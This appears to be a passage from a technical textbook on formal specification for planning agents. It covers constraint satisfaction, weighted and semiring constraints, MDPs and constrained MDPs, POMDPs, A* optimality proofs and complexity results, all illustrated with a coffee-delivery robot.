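The crudest way to solve such a problem is to try every combination of values. *Backtracking* improves on this by giving the variables values one at a time and testing each constraint as soon as all its variables have values. When a test fails, the program tries the next value for the latest variable, and when it runs out of values, it goes back to the previous variable.

If the program chooses the route first and starts with the detour, the search goes like this:

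1. Detour, 9:40: the coffee isn't ready.
2. Detour, 9:50: the robot arrives at 10:05. No departure times remain, so the program goes back and changes the route.
3. Corridor, 9:40: the coffee isn't ready.
4. Corridor, 9:50: every constraint holds.

Steps 1 and 3 fail for the same reason, which has nothing to do with the route. With a hundred routes, the program could repeat this failure a hundred times. Such repetition, called *thrashing*, tends to make backtracking's running time grow exponentially with the number of variables, on average as well as in the worst case. Choosing the departure first would avoid the repetition here, but Mackworth uses a five-variable network to argue that reordering doesn't really solve the problem.

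### Arc consistency

His remedy is to delete impossible values before the search starts. The program first drops any value that breaks a constraint on a single variable, which removes 9:40. It then checks variables two at a time with a procedure called REVISE. For each value of one variable, REVISE looks for a value of the other that satisfies the constraint between them, and deletes the first value if it finds none. A network is *arc consistent* when REVISE can delete nothing more.

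In the example, REVISE looks for a departure time that fits the detour. The only time left, 9:50, doesn't fit, so REVISE removes the detour. Each domain now has one value, and the program has solved the problem without guessing.

The order of the checks matters. If the program had compared routes with departures before dropping 9:40, it would have kept the detour, because a robot that leaves at 9:40 and takes the detour arrives before ten. So after each deletion, the program has to check some pairs again. The simplest algorithm, AC-1, repeats every check until a whole round changes nothing. AC-3 keeps a queue of checks and, after each deletion, puts back only those the deletion could affect.

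Arc consistency doesn't guarantee that a solution exists, according to *Background*, part of the documentation for the ECLiPSe constraint-programming system. Suppose the robot has deliveries for three rooms, each at 9:00 or 9:10, and can't make two at once. Whichever time one room gets, any other room, considered alone, can have the other time, so REVISE deletes nothing. But three deliveries don't fit into two slots. A stronger check, *path consistency*, would detect the problem because it checks whether a pair of values for two variables leaves a possible value for a third. ECLiPSe's documentation describes it as usually requiring too much computation.

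There is probably no fast way around this. Mackworth points out that a fast method for making every implied constraint explicit could also be used to determine quickly whether three colours are enough for a map-like graph, and nobody has a fast general method for that problem. Solvers therefore mix the two techniques. They guess a value, delete whatever the guess rules out, and back up if a domain becomes empty.

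### When no solution exists

The other half of the office instruction is that the robot must not disturb anyone in the corridor between 9:45 and 10:00. We assume driving through counts as a disturbance.

| Departure | Route | Arrival | Broken constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | corridor | 9:45 | coffee not ready |
| 9:40 | detour | 9:55 | coffee not ready |
| 9:50 | corridor | 9:55 | disturbance in the corridor |
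| 9:50 | detour | 10:05 | too late |

No solution remains. Enforcing arc consistency is enough to prove this, since the only possible departure time is 9:50 and it fits neither route. The problem is *over-constrained*, so a solver for hard constraints can only report failure.

That report is useful because it lets the designer find the conflict between the demands before the robot sets off. But the person who asked for coffee probably wanted the robot to do something. One approach is *maximal satisfaction*, which means choosing the assignment that breaks the fewest constraints. It doesn't help here, because every row of the table breaks exactly one constraint. The four options therefore tie, including two in which the robot arrives without coffee.

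Weights break the tie. Each constraint gets a cost for breaking it, and the solver looks for the lowest total. Suppose the designer sets these costs:

- no coffee: 10
- too late: 6
- disturbance: 3

Leaving at 9:40 carries a penalty of 10 by either route. Leaving at 9:50 carries a penalty of 6 by the detour and 3 by the corridor, so the robot leaves at 9:50, drives through the corridor and disturbs people. If the designer raises the penalty for a disturbance from 3 to 8, the 9:50 detour has the lowest penalty, and Dana gets her coffee at 10:05. The robot's behavior changes because of this one number, which the original instruction doesn't determine.

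The form of the penalty also matters. Suppose the designer keeps disturbance at 8 but replaces the flat 6 for lateness with 2 for every minute after ten. The detour's penalty is now 10, so the robot takes the corridor again. A designer could defend any of these choices. The solver finds the best answer each time, but the designer largely determines that answer by choosing the weights.

### One definition for hard, weighted and fuzzy constraints

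Researchers developed many ways to relax constraints, each with its own theory and algorithms. Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi (1997), in *Semiring-based constraint satisfaction and optimization*, brought them under one definition. A constraint no longer just allows or forbids a combination of values. It gives the combination a level, which might be a cost or a degree of preference. The kind of level and the rules for handling it come from an algebraic structure called a *c-semiring*, written ⟨*A*, +, ×, **0**, **1**⟩:

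- *A* is the set of possible levels.
- × combines the levels that different constraints give to the same candidate solution.
- + compares levels: *b* is at least as good as *a* exactly when *a* + *b* = *b*.
- **0** is the worst level and **1** the best.

The signs + and × stand for whatever operations suit the case, provided they obey certain laws. These laws ensure that the order in which the solver combines constraints makes no difference, that adding a constraint can never improve a candidate's level, and that a single **0** from any constraint reduces the candidate's overall level to **0**.

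The coffee problem fits all three kinds. The weighted column below uses the first set of costs. The fuzzy column uses levels from 0 to 1. A satisfied constraint gets 1, a disturbance 0.7, lateness 0.4 and no coffee 0.

| | Hard | Weighted | Fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0 or 1 | costs from 0 to ∞ | 0 to 1 |
| Combine with (×) | and | addition | minimum |
| Choose with (+) | or | minimum | maximum |
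| Worst and best level | 0 and 1 | ∞ and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 9:40, either route | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 9:50, corridor | 0 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 9:50, detour | 0 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Best available | 0 | 3 | 0.7 |

The hard column ends in 0 because no solution exists. The corridor is the best option in the other two. In the weighted version, a designer can also mix hard and soft constraints by giving some violations, such as arriving without coffee, an infinite penalty.

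Weighted and fuzzy constraints agree here only because each option breaks a single constraint. Suppose one delivery satisfies three constraints at levels of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and another satisfies them at 1, 1 and 0.5. The fuzzy method compares the worst levels and prefers the first delivery, 0.6 to 0.5. The weighted method adds up the shortfalls, which total 1.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and prefers the second. *Semiring-Based CSPs and Valued CSPs* (Bistarelli, Montanari and colleagues, 1999) compares the fuzzy method to the egalitarian view of social welfare, which favors helping whoever is worst off, and the weighted method to the utilitarian view, which favors increasing total welfare. The comparison is literal if each constraint represents a different colleague's wishes. The paper also constructs a c-semiring that compares the worst levels first and uses the sum only to break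 ties.

A c-semiring doesn't have to rank every pair of solutions. The designer can score lateness and disturbance separately instead of adding them. The corridor is then better on one and the detour on the other, so neither is better overall. The solver can return both and let a person choose. If it must return only one, someone has to set priorities between lateness and disturbance, which takes the same kind of judgement as choosing weights.

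The choice of operations also affects how easily a computer can solve the problem. Arc consistency makes implied constraints explicit, which is harmless for hard and fuzzy constraints because repeating one changes nothing (the minimum of 0.7 and 0.7 is still 0.7). But if the program counts a cost of 3 twice, it becomes 6, which changes the problem. Bistarelli, Fargier and colleagues, in *Semiring-Based and Valued CSPs Revisited*, recount how Thomas Schiex solved this in 2000 with a method that moves costs between constraints, subtracting from one what it adds to another. Solvers built on this idea have helped researchers assign radio frequencies and design new proteins. The same retrospective mentions programs that extract preferences from past solutions, which might be a source of weights. An office with records of good deliveries could try this, though the records would have to include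 cases in which the demands conflicted.

### Constraints in a real office

Around 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute used a system called Electric Elves, or E-Elves, which gave each member a software agent called Friday. These agents ran into similar conflicts. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes more than six months of use, in which the agents rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found people to give talks.

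Friday often had to work out whether its user would get to a meeting on time. It could decide by itself, ask the user, or delay the meeting to gain time. A wrong decision could inconvenience the whole group, but constant questions were disruptive. Friday used a Markov decision process to weigh these drawbacks. Its designers reported that it chose sensibly over many thousands of decisions.

Even so, users sometimes wanted a say in how Friday decided, for instance to make sure that it left certain decisions to them. The designers therefore added safety constraints, with which a user could forbid Friday to take a particular action or require it to take one. Scerri and colleagues could offer these as guarantees because they are hard constraints, which Friday cannot break for a benefit elsewhere, although it makes such trade-offs in its other decisions.

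Such guarantees can hold only if the constraints leave the agent at least one option. A user might give Friday four constraints over several months. It must not decide for her whether she will attend a client meeting, interrupt her while she is on the telephone, or delay meetings with clients. If she is missing when a meeting is about to begin, it must do something about it. If she is still on the telephone two minutes before a client meeting, Friday may not decide for her, interrupt to ask her, delay the meeting or do nothing. Any three of the constraints would have left it one option, so a program that checked each new constraint against the earlier ones one at a time would have missed the conflict.

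## How does a Markov decision process describe a task?

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task by listing the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take there, the probability of each result and the reward for each step. A solver then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Unlike the logical rules and hard constraints described so far, an MDP can include chance and lets the solver compare outcomes that are each only partly good.

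The coffee delivery example has so far assumed that the corridor always takes five minutes. In a real office, someone with a ladder may block it, and the robot then has to roll back to the kitchen. Suppose the robot has enough time for either route and gets through the corridor on 80% of attempts. A STRIPS operator has only one list of effects, so the designer would have to write either that the corridor leads to Dana's office or that it doesn't. Accepting only plans that are certain to work would rule out the corridor even if it were clear 999 times in 1,000, while accepting any plan that might work would allow it even if it were clear only once in 1,000. Weighted constraints allow trade-offs, but the penalty table for the coffee delivery still gave each choice a single known outcome.

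### The parts of an MDP

An MDP consists of:

- a set of states *S*
- a set of actions *A*
- transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the number of points for that step
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In the coffee delivery example, suppose the detour takes two steps and always succeeds, and a delivery earns 10 points. The robot starts in the kitchen with a full cup.

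| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | corridor | delivered | 0.8 | 10 |
| kitchen | corridor | kitchen | 0.2 | 0 |
| kitchen | detour | halfway | 1 | 0 |
| halfway | continue | delivered | 1 | 10 |

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* describe a state as a summary of the past sufficient to predict the future, as positions and momenta are in classical mechanics. A designer can easily break this assumption by accident. If the person with the ladder stays for an hour, a robot that has just failed to get through will probably fail again, so 0.8 is wrong for the second attempt. The designer then has to add the failed attempt to the state.

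The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards:

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

With *γ* = 0.9, a delivery in the first step is worth 10, in the second 9 and in the third 8.1. The 0.9 can represent a preference for early coffee, or a 10% chance after each step that Dana cancels her request. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends.

### The Bellman equation

The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy. The best achievable values, written *V*\*, satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

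*V*\*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γV*\*(*s*′)], summing over *s*′

The best value of a state is thus the expected reward for the best next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. In the kitchen, the robot compares two actions. The detour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The corridor earns 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot in the kitchen, one step later:

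*V* = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × *V*

*V* = 8 / 0.82 ≈ 9.76

So the robot should take the corridor, and try again if it fails. The equation can also show that a value is wrong. If the kitchen were worth 9, one corridor attempt followed by the detour would be worth 8 + 0.18 × 9 = 9.62, which is more than 9, so 9 can't be the best value.

The equation is named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. His paper *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) discusses a machine that makes items one after another and has several hidden sources of failure. The state records how many items the machine has made since someone last examined each source. Before each item, the operator can keep producing, inspect the machine or replace parts. The lowest expected cost of making *N* items is the immediate cost of the best decision plus the lowest expected cost of the remaining *N* − 1. Bellman called the idea behind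 this the principle of optimality. His version had no discount factor. Instead, he studied what happens as *N* grows and proved that, under certain conditions, the average cost per item approaches a constant.

Ronald Howard came to the same kind of model through mail-order retail. Howard (2002) recalls a study for Sears, Roebuck that sorted customers into about 50 states, and a customer's state could change every season. The reward was the profit from a customer less the cost of the catalogues mailed. The best policy gave up some immediate profit, because a catalogue that loses money this season may turn someone into a regular customer. The predicted gain was a few percent, or several million dollars a year, and Howard reports that results on the full customer set closely matched the predictions. His search for a faster way to compute such policies led to his 1960 book, *Dynamic Programming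 and Markov Processes*.

### Putting a price on disturbance

An MDP has one reward function, so everything the designer cares about has to go into the same number. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, quotes this claim and looks for the conditions a goal must meet for it to be true.

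So far, the coffee example gives a nonzero reward only for delivery. The speaker also said not to disturb anyone. Suppose every attempt at the corridor disturbs the people who work along it. The designer can subtract *c* points per attempt, which makes the corridor's value (8 − *c*) / 0.82, while the detour's value remains 9.

| Charge per attempt | Corridor | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
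| 0 | 9.76 | 9 | corridor |
| 0.50 | 9.15 | 9 | corridor |
| 0.60 | 9.02 | 9 | corridor |
| 0.65 | 8.96 | 9 | detour |
| 1.00 | 8.54 | 9 | detour |

The robot's choice changes at *c* = 0.62. At 0.60, it makes an average of 1.25 corridor attempts every morning, and at 0.65 it never makes any. The instruction doesn't specify *c*, just as it doesn't specify the penalties for soft constraints. The designer has to decide whether avoiding one disturbance is worth slightly more or less than 6.2% of a cup of coffee.

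The threshold also depends on the rest of the model. If the designer raises the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99, perhaps because the steps are shorter than first thought, the detour's slowness matters less and the choice flips at about 0.06. If the corridor gets busier and attempts succeed only 70% of the time, it flips at 0.43. A penalty of 0.50 then sends the robot on the detour, even though nobody's view of disturbance has changed. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) note in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that suitable penalties depend on the transition probabilities, which an agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know beforehand.

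### Setting a limit instead

A designer may find it easier to say how much disturbance is acceptable than what it is worth. In a *constrained MDP*, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference, the agent maximises one expected sum while keeping another under a limit *d*:

maximise E[Σ *γᵗr*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *γᵗc*ₜ] ≤ *d*

E is the expected value, *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *c*ₜ is the cost at that step. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

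Suppose the robot pays nothing for disturbance, but its expected discounted number of corridor attempts may not exceed 0.5. An attempt in the first step counts as 1, one in the second step as 0.9, and so on. A robot that always takes the corridor makes 1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22 discounted attempts, which is too many. One that always takes the detour makes none, and gets 9. The best policy lies between these. Before setting off, the robot takes the corridor route with probability 0.41 and the detour with probability 0.59:

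attempts: 0.41 × 1.22 ≈ 0.5

value: 0.41 × 9.76 + 0.59 × 9 ≈ 9.31

Mixing the routes helps only because of the limit. The value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts, so it can't exceed the value of the better route. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, points out that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no chance and doesn't depend on the starting state. The limit forbids always taking the better route, but by choosing at random, the robot can take it as often as the limit allows.

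The same result appears on a graph of each policy's value against its expected number of attempts. The detour is at (0, 9), the corridor is at (1.22, 9.76), and mixtures of the two fill the line between them. If the expected number of attempts is limited to 0.5, the best mixture has a value of 9.31. For larger problems, the lecture chapter *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a shape with flat sides, whose corners are the policies without randomness. A linear objective always has a best point at a corner, but a limit can cut off that corner and leave the best remaining point on an edge.

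The robot can also toss its coin before every attempt rather than once in the morning. It then takes the corridor with probability 0.459 each time, which is higher than before because a robot that fails may switch to the detour on the next toss. The frequencies are the same, so this policy is also worth 9.31. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if any policy meets all *M* limits, some optimal policy uses at most *M* more actions than a policy without randomness. With one limit, the robot has to toss a coin in only one state.

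Even the right penalty per attempt can't reliably replace the limit. The line in the plot rises by 0.62 for each extra attempt, and the best route changes at exactly that penalty. At that penalty, the corridor, the detour and every mixture of them have a value of 9, so a solver could return any of them, including the policy that always takes the corridor and breaks the limit. At any other penalty, one route is strictly better. Szepesvári argues more generally that the correct penalty makes the desired policy one of the best, along with others that may violate the limit.

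Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this happens in a simple patrol task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a station between them. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the three places makes an agent learn to split its time correctly. They solve this by changing the weights while the agent works, raising a region's weight when the agent has spent too little time there and lowering it after long visits. They include the current weights in the state. They prove that under certain assumptions the long-run averages then meet the requirements, with a reward close to the best possible. An office robot built this way would raise its penalty for disturbance after a morning in the corridor and lower it after a quiet morning.

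Szepesvári expects people to object to randomness because of concerns about accountability and explanation. If someone in the corridor asks why the robot interrupted her on Tuesday but not on Monday, the only answer is that its random choice came out differently. A designer can insist on a policy without randomness, which in this example means taking the detour and losing 0.31 points. In larger problems, even finding out whether such a policy can meet the limits is NP-hard, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist.

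### Why a limit on an average forbids no single act

The mixed policy keeps the average at 0.5, but individual mornings vary. The robot makes no attempts on 59% of mornings, at least one on the other 41%, and three or more on about 1.6%. The original instruction was not to disturb anyone, but the limit only restricts how often the robot disturbs people on average. It would allow these attempts even on a morning when a colleague is interviewing someone in the corridor.

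A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed that limit in some runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 runs and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well under a limit of 25, but one run in ten costs four times the limit.

They also tested five standard learning algorithms on simulated robots that navigate among hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per run. The average over the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these robots also exceeded the limit on average across all runs, so the figures mix two kinds of failure. The clearest example of the problem described here is an algorithm called CPO, which on one task averaged 19 across all runs but 139 over the worst tenth. It also achieved little of its task.

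In research on "safe" learning, "safe" often means safe on average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, defines safety as keeping the expected cost within a limit and states that an individual run may exceed that limit.

A limit of zero is the exception, because if costs can't be negative and their expected sum is zero, the probability of any cost is zero. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) describes how to use this to cap the cost of every step. The designer counts only the part of each step's cost above the cap, and requires the expected sum of these excesses to be zero. For the office robot, a limit of zero attempts at the corridor leaves only the detour, as a hard constraint would.

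The designer can cap the total for each run by including the remaining budget in the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a version by Sootla and colleagues in which the reward drops to minus infinity once the agent exceeds the budget. Suppose the robot may try the corridor at most once a morning. The kitchen then splits into two states, one with the attempt still available and one with it used up. In the second state, only the detour remains, worth 9. In the first, the robot should try the corridor, for a value of 9.62. The robot doesn't need to choose at random, and it never tries the corridor twice in one morning.

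Such a cap is harder to meet when an agent has to learn. Tetteh and Fleming tested a remaining-budget method with a finite penalty, and three others, on a hazardous navigation task. As the penalties grew, the robots stopped accomplishing anything, yet their worst runs stayed far above the limit. On two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst runs within the limit without much loss of performance. They suggest that success depends on whether an agent can reliably produce runs that are both safe and useful.

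### Forbidding sequences of actions

Constrained MDPs usually assign a cost to each step and add up the costs. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) points out that this assumes the designer knows the exact costs and that each depends only on the current state and action. One knock at Dana's door may be fine and a second one a minute later annoying, but if the state doesn't record the first knock, both get the same cost.

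Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, let the designer describe forbidden sequences directly. One of their rules prohibits dithering, which they define as moving left, right, left, right or the reverse. Each move is harmless on its own. The method works as follows:

1. A translator turns each step of the agent into a symbol, such as *l* for left or *r* for right.
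2. A finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states, reads the symbols and keeps track of how much of a forbidden sequence has already occurred.
3. The designer assigns a cost to each state of the automaton, usually zero except where the forbidden sequence is complete.
4. The automaton's state becomes part of the MDP's state, so the agent can take its own recent history into account.

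An automaton for the knocking rule needs three states: no knock yet, one knock, and rule broken. The fact Disturbed, added to the STRIPS model to enforce an "always" formula, served the same purpose with only two states.

Quint and colleagues tested the method on twelve simulated navigation tasks. In nine of them, agents with access to the automaton's state violated the constraint less than agents without it. Sometimes this access also made the agents worse at the task. On the simplest task, violations fell from 93% to 43% of an unconstrained agent's level, and reward fell from 92% to 75%.

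In a stricter version, the program checks each action on the automaton before the agent takes it. If the action would complete a forbidden sequence, the program substitutes the agent's next-best choice. The agent is then guaranteed never to break the rule as long as it has a permitted action left, which was also the condition for Friday's safety constraints. Suppose the robot must never be in the corridor during a fire alarm. If the alarm starts when the robot is halfway along, staying and moving both break the rule, so checking one step ahead is too late. The robot would have had to consider the chance of an alarm before entering, which requires a model of the environment.

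### When the agent can't see the state

An MDP assumes that the robot knows which state it is in, but the robot can't see through Dana's door to tell whether she is on the telephone. A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one given the last action and the resulting state (Sutton and Barto, *Partial Observability*). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought methods for such problems into AI from operations research. The agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state, and uses it to choose actions. Suppose the robot starts with a 30% belief that Dana is on the telephone. It listens at the door, where it would hear a voice 90% of the time if she is and 20% of the time if she isn't, because she may have the radio on. If it hears a voice, its belief rises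 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. Listening doesn't deliver the coffee, but it can still be the best action if it prevents a knock that carries a large penalty. A POMDP is much harder to solve than an MDP, since even two states allow infinitely many beliefs.

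## Why can a formally specified task be solved optimally?

A solver can guarantee the best solution because a formal specification fixes what counts as a solution and how any two solutions compare. For example, "No sequence of these operators reaches the goal in fewer than four steps" is a mathematical statement that someone can prove, while "This is the best way to bring Dana coffee" is an opinion. An *optimality guarantee* is a proof that no other solution scores better under the specification and the model as written.

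The four-step STRIPS plan for the coffee task has a short proof of this kind. The robot must fill a cup, which it can do only in the kitchen, and put it down in the office. It starts in the lobby, so it must also go to the kitchen and later to the office. Every plan therefore needs at least four actions, and this one has exactly four.

Running the plan shows that four steps are enough, but only the counting argument shows that three are too few, because it covers every possible plan. Solvers need a similar argument to rule out all the other candidates without trying each one.

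### A* search

Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published the search algorithm A* in 1968, in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. A* keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored. Each state *n* on the list has a score:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

*g* is the cost of the lowest-cost route found so far from the start to *n*, and *h* is an estimate of the cost from *n* to the goal. A* repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring state from the list and adds the states reachable from it in one action. It stops when the state it removes is a goal.

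Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen with a full cup. The middle of the corridor is 2 minutes away, and the office is 3 minutes further. The lift is 6 minutes away, and the office is 9 minutes from there. If the estimates of the remaining time are correct, the corridor scores 2 + 3 = 5 and the lift scores 6 + 9 = 15. A* explores the corridor, finds a 5-minute route to the office, and stops.

Now suppose the estimate for the corridor is 20 minutes. The corridor then scores 22, so A* explores the lift first and finds a 15-minute route to the office. Because 15 is less than 22, A* returns this detour without exploring the corridor further, which shows that an estimate that is too high can make it miss the best plan.

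An estimate is *admissible* if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. With an admissible estimate, A* always returns a lowest-cost plan if one exists. To see why, suppose A* is about to return a plan of cost *C* although a plan of cost *C*\* < *C* exists.

1. A* hasn't explored the cheaper plan to its end, so at least one state on that plan is still on the list. Let *n* be the first such state.
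2. A* has explored everything before *n* on the cheaper plan, so it has found the cheapest route to *n*. (This requires A* to reconsider a state if it later finds a cheaper way there.)
3. The estimate *h*(*n*) is at most the true remaining cost, so *f*(*n*) ≤ *C*\*.
4. The goal state that A* is about to take off the list has a score of *C*, which is higher. But A* always takes the lowest score, so it would have taken *n* first. This contradicts the assumption.

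*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks to show that an estimate is never too high, without knowing the true cost. The estimate must be zero in every goal state, and no action may lower it by more than the action costs. The estimate then has to fall from its starting value to zero along any plan, so the plan costs at least that starting value.

One of their examples is a lift that carries passengers. The estimate counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already aboard, and one for each other floor where the lift has to stop. If the lift is on the ground floor and two people are waiting there, one going to the third floor and one to the fifth, the estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The best plan also has six actions: two boardings, two moves and two exits.

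An estimate of zero everywhere is also admissible. A* still returns an optimal plan with it, but the estimate does not guide the search. A better admissible estimate saves time, and the plan is still optimal.

### Constraint search

Backtracking is also guaranteed to find a solution to a constraint problem if one exists, so if the search ends without finding one, there is none. Every complete assignment lies on exactly one branch of the search, so a program that visited every branch would check every assignment. Backtracking skips some branches, so we still have to show that those contain no solutions.

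Backtracking skips a branch when the values chosen so far break a constraint, because every assignment further down that branch includes the same values and breaks the same constraint. Arc consistency deletes a value only when some other variable has no compatible value left, so no solution can use the deleted value. Any number of these deletions therefore leaves the set of solutions unchanged.

For weighted constraints, a program can keep the lowest-penalty solution found so far and skip any branch whose penalty is already at least as high. In the over-constrained coffee problem, the best option was the 9:50 corridor, with a penalty of 3. Once the program has found it, it can skip every option that leaves at 9:40, because arriving without coffee adds a penalty of 10.

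This shortcut, called *branch and bound*, is valid only if further constraints can never lower the cost. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 8 for arriving by 9:50. Leaving at 9:40 through the corridor then costs 10 − 8 = 2, which is the lowest cost of any option, but a program that skipped that branch at a cost of 10 would miss it. The laws for c-semirings rule out such bonuses.

### Why value iteration converges

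For an MDP, the usual proof uses an operator *T* built from the Bellman equation. Given any table *V* of guessed values, one per state, *T* substitutes *V* for *V*\* in the right-hand side of that equation to produce an improved table, *TV*.

*Value iteration* starts with any table, such as all zeros, and applies *T* repeatedly. *T* leaves the table of true values, *V*\*, unchanged.

*T* brings any two tables closer together. Suppose tables *V* and *W* differ by at most *d* in any state. For a fixed action, replacing *V* with *W* changes the discounted value of the next state by at most *γd*, since the probabilities add up to 1. If no action's value changes by more than *γd*, the value of the best action can't either, so *TV* and *TW* differ by at most *γd*. A mapping that multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor below 1 is called a *contraction*.

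When *γ* is less than 1, the correct values *V*\* are unique, and value iteration converges to them from any starting table. If two tables both satisfy the Bellman equation, *T* leaves the distance *d* between them unchanged. But *T* also reduces that distance to at most *γd*, so *d* must be 0. Value iteration converges because each round multiplies the distance to *V*\* by at most *γ*.

The same argument bounds the error after *k* rounds:

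largest error ≤ *γᵏ* / (1 − *γ*) × largest change in the first round

In the coffee MDP, *γ* is 0.9. If all values start at zero, the largest change in the first round is 10, in the halfway state, so the bound is 100 × 0.9ᵏ.

| Rounds | Value of the kitchen | Actual error there | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.76 | 90 |
| 2 | 9.44 | 0.32 | 81 |
| 3 | 9.699 | 0.057 | 73 |
| 5 | 9.754 | 0.002 | 59 |
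| 88 | 9.756 | practically 0 | 0.01 |

The bound is very loose here because it has to cover MDPs in which rewards continue forever, while this delivery usually ends after a step or two. It also depends heavily on the discount factor. With *γ* = 0.99 and the same first change, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 1,146 rounds.

A small error in the values can cause a larger loss when the robot acts on them. If the values are off by at most *ε*, choosing the action that looks best in each state loses at most 2*γε* / (1 − *γ*) in expected return. For *ε* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.9, this bound is 0.18. In the kitchen, the detour is worth 0.76 less than the corridor, so a policy that loses at most 0.18 must take the corridor, which makes it optimal even though the program's values are still approximate.

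The proof also shows why a finite discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that needs neither randomness nor memory. In every state, at least one action reaches the maximum in the Bellman equation, and a policy that always picks such an action earns *V*\*. Remembering how the robot reached the kitchen can't improve on this, because future probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and what the robot does next.

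### What optimality costs

These proofs show that the methods give the right answer eventually. How long that takes depends on the language of the specification.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Solving an MDP with every state listed | polynomial time |
| Finding a solution to a constraint problem | NP-complete |
| Finding a STRIPS plan | PSPACE-complete |
| Solving a POMDP with a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
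| Solving a POMDP with no limit on steps | undecidable |

For an NP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder, partly because a short task description can require a very long plan. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, so even writing down the answer takes a long time.

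Tom Bylander proved the result for STRIPS in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994). It applies to deciding whether any plan exists, even without requiring the shortest one. Planning remains this hard even if every operator has at most two preconditions and two effects, like the operator for filling a cup. Simple actions therefore don't make planning easy in general, though many particular tasks, including the coffee delivery, are easy.

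Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis published the result for MDPs, and the one for POMDPs with limited steps, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). MDPs look easier than STRIPS problems, even though they include chance, because the two results measure problem size differently. STRIPS describes states through facts, while the MDP result assumes a list of all states. An office described by 50 true-or-false facts has 2^50 states, or about 10^15. Value iteration takes time polynomial in that number, which is too long to be practical.

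Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program, however fast the computer, can correctly determine for every POMDP without a step limit whether some policy reaches the goal with more than a given probability. Discounting later rewards makes an approximate solution possible. With *γ* = 0.9 and at most 10 points per step, everything after the first 100 steps is worth less than 0.003 points in total, so a program can ignore those later steps and still get within 0.003 of the best value. It may still be unable to determine whether that value exceeds an exact threshold.

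Optimal planning can also take a lot of computation on ordinary benchmarks. Pereira and colleagues ran Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, on 1,170 tasks with 300 seconds of computing time each, and it solved 272.

### When the agent has to learn the model

The solvers so far start with a complete model. A learning agent has to estimate the probabilities by trying actions, and bad luck in those tries can mislead it, so nobody can guarantee that it will find the best policy. The standard substitute is a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee: after a certain number of tries, the agent has, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a policy whose value is within *ε* of the best. The person asking for the guarantee chooses *δ* and *ε*.

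Algorithms with such guarantees exist for discounted rewards. For linear temporal logic, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that they exist only for formulas whose truth can always be decided within a fixed, finite number of steps. "Eventually delivered" is not such a formula, because after any number of steps without a delivery, one could still come later.

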